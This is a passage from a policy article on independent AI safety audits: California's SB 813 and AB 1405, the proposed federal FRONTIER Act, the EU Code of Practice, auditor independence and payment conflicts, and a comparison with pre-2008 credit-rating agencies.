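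SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to review its criteria for verifiers "regularly" but sets no interval, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may spot rules that favour one of them, but they will be less inclined to object to rules that all of them can easily meet.

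### Competence, payment and inspection

Good rules can still fail when a poor assessor applies them. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which firms can do the work, and that he would build an accreditation system first. The trial file could serve as the accreditation exam. Applicants would apply the rules to a file with planted defects and would have to find most of the defects without reporting many that weren't there. This would be more informative than a CV, as long as the examiners kept the files secret and replaced them often.

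Money threatens auditors' independence, and so does their need for access to the labs. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote the registry law, has heard the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what evaluators avoid saying so that the labs will let them back in.

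SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a verifier could still favor the company in the hope of repeat business. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. ARI would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator. A pool would reduce only the financial pressure on evaluators. Companies could still withhold access, so access also has to be a right, guaranteed by law or by a contract that covers several audits.

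ARI would also cap the share of an assessor's income from any one developer. With a cap of 20%, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least five of them as clients, and the United States has barely more than that. The cap would have to be loose at first, or assessors would need other work. ARI also wants assessors to rotate. A new team notices things the old one had stopped questioning, but it has to spend its first weeks learning the developer's systems.

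California's registry law, AB 1405, deals mainly with personal conflicts of interest. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months. They must also keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. The official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

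Someone also has to inspect the assessors. Under AB 1405, members of the public can report misconduct, and the state agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints are a weak way to detect lenient audits, because the developer is happy with the result and outsiders can't see the evidence. ARI's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies in the United States. A similar body for AI audits could take a few finished audits each year, repeat part of the work from the original evidence and compare the conclusions.

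Liability gives assessors another reason to be careful, but too much could keep them out of the market. According to Fathom, nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm. ARI would give verifiers limited protection from liability while government examiners duplicate their work, and would reduce that protection once others rely mainly on the verifiers.

### The credit-rating comparison

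In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, doubts that safeguards of this kind can fix a competitive market for audits. Scholl compares AI verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst was unwilling to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but this didn't prevent the problem. A strict agency lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only about a decade later, and they were too small to threaten its survival.

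AI developers who choose their own verifiers could shop around in the same way. Scholl expects verifiers to provide the minimum safety the government requires and to compete on speed and cost. Customers may not object, because a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Assigning verifiers at random would stop the shopping, but Scholl argues it would also remove the competition meant to improve testing methods.

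Supporters of licensed verification see competition as the best way to keep up with the technology. When two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Fathom (2026) praised the bill for holding both developers and verifiers to a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice. Revocation could end a verifier's whole business, which is a greater threat than the rating agencies faced.

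That threat is credible only if the government finds out about bad work in time. If a careless verifier has five clients, each with a 2% chance per year of a catastrophe that a good verifier would have prevented, the first catastrophe would come after ten years on average. A regulator that judges verifiers by real-world outcomes would learn too late, as Scholl argues about the rating agencies. Inspections and planted defects can reveal careless work within months, so the case for licensing depends heavily on them.

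Competition can survive even if the government assigns verifiers. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review. The government could also assign more work to verifiers that did well in inspections, so they would compete to find defects. This requires enough qualified verifiers, and the field is small. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns of a possible bottleneck and says the bill would have a federal watchdog examine the market's capacity and independence every year.

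### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Must a developer get an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| California's SB 813, on designated verifiers | Enacted; the agency has yet to publish its criteria | No |
| California's AB 1405, on the auditor registry | Enacted; registration becomes compulsory for auditors on 1 January 2029 | No |
| California expert group's report | Recommendations | Yes, if the legislature adopts them |
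| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House of Representatives | Yes, for large developers, if it passes |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, though providers of the most capable models must evaluate them |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes, for signatories |

**California.** SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but not to have outsiders verify them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two audit laws on 9 September. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, but SB 813 gives them one reason to, because an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

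Both laws define a "covered" audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may therefore fall outside the definition, in which case an unregistered group could still carry it out after 2029.

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that an executive order of 18 September moved this deadline up to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry. The order also convened four experts, and Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts want the state to set baseline standards and require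 independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters, they also recommend licensing verifiers and considering whether state officials should assign them to developers. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote a 2023 proposal for licensed private regulators that Scholl describes as similar to Fathom's. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations.

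**Congress.** The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a company's duties depend on its size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

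Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large ones would also need licensed verifiers to assess continually whether those frameworks are adequate, according to BillTrack50. ARI would never delegate the judgment of whether frameworks are adequate, because that judgment helps to decide what the next standards should require. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers and would have 180 days to make rules on licensing and on the minimum content of frameworks.

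The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, could reintroduce it. Trahan says the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

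The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but lets them use their own staff. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or their own early search found no qualified evaluator. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a developer from outside testing, but the developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

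Until more of these measures take effect, enforcement in the United States will depend mostly on contracts. An expert who writes audit rules this winter should have the developer sign them before the work starts. The signed terms should make the fee due whatever the result and give the assessor the right to report any breach publicly.
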